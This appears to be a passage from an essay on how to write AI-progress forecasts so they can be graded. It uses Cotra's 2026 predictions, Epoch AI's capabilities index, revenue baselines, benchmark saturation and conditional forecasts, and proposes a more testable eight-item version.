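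The index is itself an estimate. For Claude Fable 5, which scored 162 in June, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval from 159 to 166. The two forecasts being compared are only 2 points apart, so an error in the index could change which one appears more accurate.

A significance test is even less informative. Both results are above Cotra's medians. If each had an even chance of that, the p-value is 0.25 for independent outcomes and 0.375 at a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the two results provide as much information as 1.3 independent outcomes. The true correlation may be lower, since OpenAI's sales stalled in the same autumn that the index set a new record.

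Cotra's medians are close to what the trends implied, so even two exact hits would have told us little about what drives AI progress. Her Bio Anchors report was easier to learn from because it stated its inputs, which let Astral Codex Ten later find the one that failed.

### A version that is easier to test

Cotra could have written the same two predictions as follows. The medians in the first two items and the revenue range are hers, and the baselines come from the calculation above. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

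1. The top score on the index among models released to the public during 2026, as listed by Epoch AI on January 31, 2027, will be 169, with a 60% range of 164 to 175.
2. The three companies' revenue for December 2026, times 12, will be $110 billion, with a 60% range of $60 billion to $300 billion. The grader will use filed accounts where they exist by June 30, 2027, and the average of press reports where they don't.
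3. There is an 80% chance that two conditions hold. No government order keeps a company's best model off the market for more than 30 days, and Epoch AI's estimate of the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter at least doubles over the year. If both hold, the medians are 170 and $120 billion. If either fails, they are 165 and $80 billion.
4. There is a 28% chance that the index and revenue both beat their baselines, a 12% chance that only the index does, a 12% chance that only revenue does, and a 48% chance that neither does.
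5. There is a 70% chance that, on December 31, some company has a finished but unreleased model that would score at least 3 points above the best public one.
6. If Epoch AI changes its scale, the grader will convert the new scores using two fixed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the index can no longer score the leading models, a forecast of 24 hours for METR's longest time horizon will replace it.
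7. The baselines are 171, with a 60% range of 168 to 174, and $145 billion, with a range of $65 billion to $325 billion.
8. A named grader with no job or investment at any of the companies will score everything once, on July 1, 2027.

This is far longer than the original, and every item has a cost.

### Definitions and dates

The revenue definition requires a six-month wait, and xAI or OpenAI may still not have published accounts by then. The wait is worthwhile only because the result is close to the dividing line. When a forecast is far off, loose wording does no harm. Cotra, for example, thought there was about an 80% chance that AI would still be unable, at the end of 2026, to write from scratch a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. After the year's AI proofs, that prediction is wrong on any sensible reading of the question, and its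 Brier score is 0.64.

Some exact definitions are useless to a grader because they depend on an experiment that no company will run. For example, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.

The data needed to resolve a question may also never appear, which is a good reason to name a second source. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert check 100 questions written by language models. Three had to be annulled, one because a US government shutdown stopped the data and two because the named sources never published what the questions needed. Bosse and colleagues put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. At that rate,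 a forecast with two questions has a 15% chance of losing at least one, if annulments are unrelated.

The rewritten forecast needs one closing date for releases and another date for reading the score. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the typical leader on the index stays on top for about seven weeks. At Cotra's growth rate, the record rises by 2 points in that time, which equals the whole gap between her forecast and the trend. Scores also change after release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model's score as 166, but by November its listed score was 169.

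### An index that changes or saturates

Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. An index built from many benchmarks lasts longer because its makers can add harder ones, and this index went from 37 benchmarks when Cotra wrote to 41 later in the year. But saturation still blurs it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the relation between a model's capability and its expected score on a benchmark:

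expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 169 should score 99.3% on it and a model with a capability of 174 should score 99.8%, which is too close to tell the two apart. Using a simplified version of the statistical model, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would determine a system's capability to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would leave an uncertainty of 4 points.

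Perfect scores also cause a problem, because no finite capability gives an expected score of 100%. Epoch AI changed its method in the autumn and now treats 100% as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22 points above. A model's other scores limit the effect of this choice, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that the cutoff can still affect the estimate. The change of method moved scores by only about a point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, but a forecaster couldn't have known that in advance.

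Expressing a score relative to two fixed models keeps it comparable if the scale changes. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that scores are meaningful only for comparing models. Cotra's 169 exceeds GPT-5's score by 0.95 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and this stays true if someone renumbers the scale. The conversion doesn't help if new benchmarks change how far apart the models are.

Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%. A model that did almost perfectly on nearly every benchmark would therefore drop out of the index, and a weaker model's score would decide the forecast. Item 6 uses METR's time horizon as a substitute in that case, but Cotra noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour time horizon accurately, so the substitute might become unreliable at the same time.

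The Manifold market handles all this by letting the resolver adjust the scores as they see fit or declare the question ambiguous. That rule takes one sentence to write, but traders have to trust the resolver. Detailed rules take longer to write and will probably miss whatever goes wrong, so a forecaster should write rules for the likely changes and leave the rest to the resolver.

### Models that the public can't use

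An index of public models provides little information about what companies have built but not released. The best public model and the best model built can quickly become different. Claude Fable 5, one of the models that Anthropic had to withdraw in June, had just taken first place on the index by one point, ProPakistani reported. A forecast about models "released during 2026" would count it, but a forecast about models "available on December 31" would have excluded it if the withdrawal order had lasted until then.

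Testing a theory about how fast companies can build AI requires information about their unreleased models, so item 5 covers those models separately. Only the companies can resolve item 5. They may release the model months later, change it first or say nothing, and a company that wants investors has a motive to exaggerate how good its unreleased model is. It would be unwise to give item 5 much weight.

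### Related questions

Cotra listed five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year, such as organizing a child's birthday party and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. She gave each about 80% and expected to get four of the five right. If the tasks are unrelated, there is a 33% chance that AI can do all five. If they succeed or fail together because they all depend on how good the next models are, the chance is 80%. Both are consistent with what she published, so a grader who sees five successes can't tell whether to count them as five outcomes or one.

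Item 4 avoids this for the index and revenue. Each has a 40% chance of beating its baseline, so both would do so 16% of the time if they were independent. The stated 28% chance of both implies a correlation of 0.5. The grader then scores one outcome with four possible results instead of scoring the index and revenue separately.

The table of four also lets people with rival theories show where they disagree. Someone who thinks slow adoption holds AI back should put more than 12% on the index beating its trend while revenue falls short, which is the combination the latest figures show. Every added question doubles the number of combinations, so a forecaster should give joint probabilities only for the pairs that matter.

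### The baseline, the grader and the stopping rule

A forecaster who chooses the baseline will be tempted to choose a weak one. The grader should approve the baseline before publication, or the forecaster should name two and report results against both. For Cotra's revenue forecast, the second baseline could have been 3.5-fold growth, which gives $107 billion.

For tasks that would be expensive to test, Cotra planned to rely on the best judgment of friends who understand current AI. Their judgment is quick and probably accurate, but a sceptic has no reason to accept it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. Independent graders cost money and still make mistakes. Bosse and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 5% for their automated grader, so a second person should check the result on important questions.

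The only drawback of the stopping rule is that everyone has to wait for the result. Cotra's supporters and critics can't announce in November that revenue is within her range or that her forecast for the index was too low. Anyone who wants a verdict that is updated as results come in should use e-values, with the baseline's updated probabilities in place from the start.

### Do conditions let the forecaster escape?

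The most serious objection is to item 3, because a forecaster who lists enough conditions will nearly always find that one of them failed. Ten independent conditions that each have a 90% chance of holding will all hold only 35% of the time. A forecaster could use such a list to look rigorous and never be tested.

The objection applies to conditions that cancel a forecast when they fail. Here, item 3 gives different medians for that case, so the grader can score the forecast either way, and the overall medians in items 1 and 2 still count. The 80% probability that the conditions will hold is also a forecast. A forecaster who says 50% instead, to make an excuse look more plausible, gets a worse Brier score if the conditions hold (0.25 instead of 0.04).

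Stating a forecast's conditions can also prevent forecasters from wrongly blaming its errors on unexpected events. *Still fit for purpose?* (Ciccarelli and Kornprobst, 2026) describes what happened when economists reran old European Central Bank projections with the actual energy prices, interest rates and exchange rates. The models still underestimated the surge in inflation, because large price shocks had affected inflation more strongly than the equations allowed, and firms and workers had raised prices and wages faster than usual. Without a record of the projections' assumptions, the bank could have continued to blame the shocks.

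A condition should count only if the grader can check it without looking at the outcome. Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, so a condition such as "algorithmic progress doesn't slow down" would seem to fail whenever the forecast failed, and so excuse the miss.

Both conditions in item 3 pass that test, and on current estimates both held in 2026. The government order lasted 19 days, within the 30-day limit, and Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of computing capacity have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The grader would therefore use the median of 170, and the forecast would be 4 points too low. If the limit had been 14 days, the condition on the government order would have failed and the grader would have used 165. The forecaster could then have cited the failed condition as an excuse, but the forecast would have been 9 points too low.
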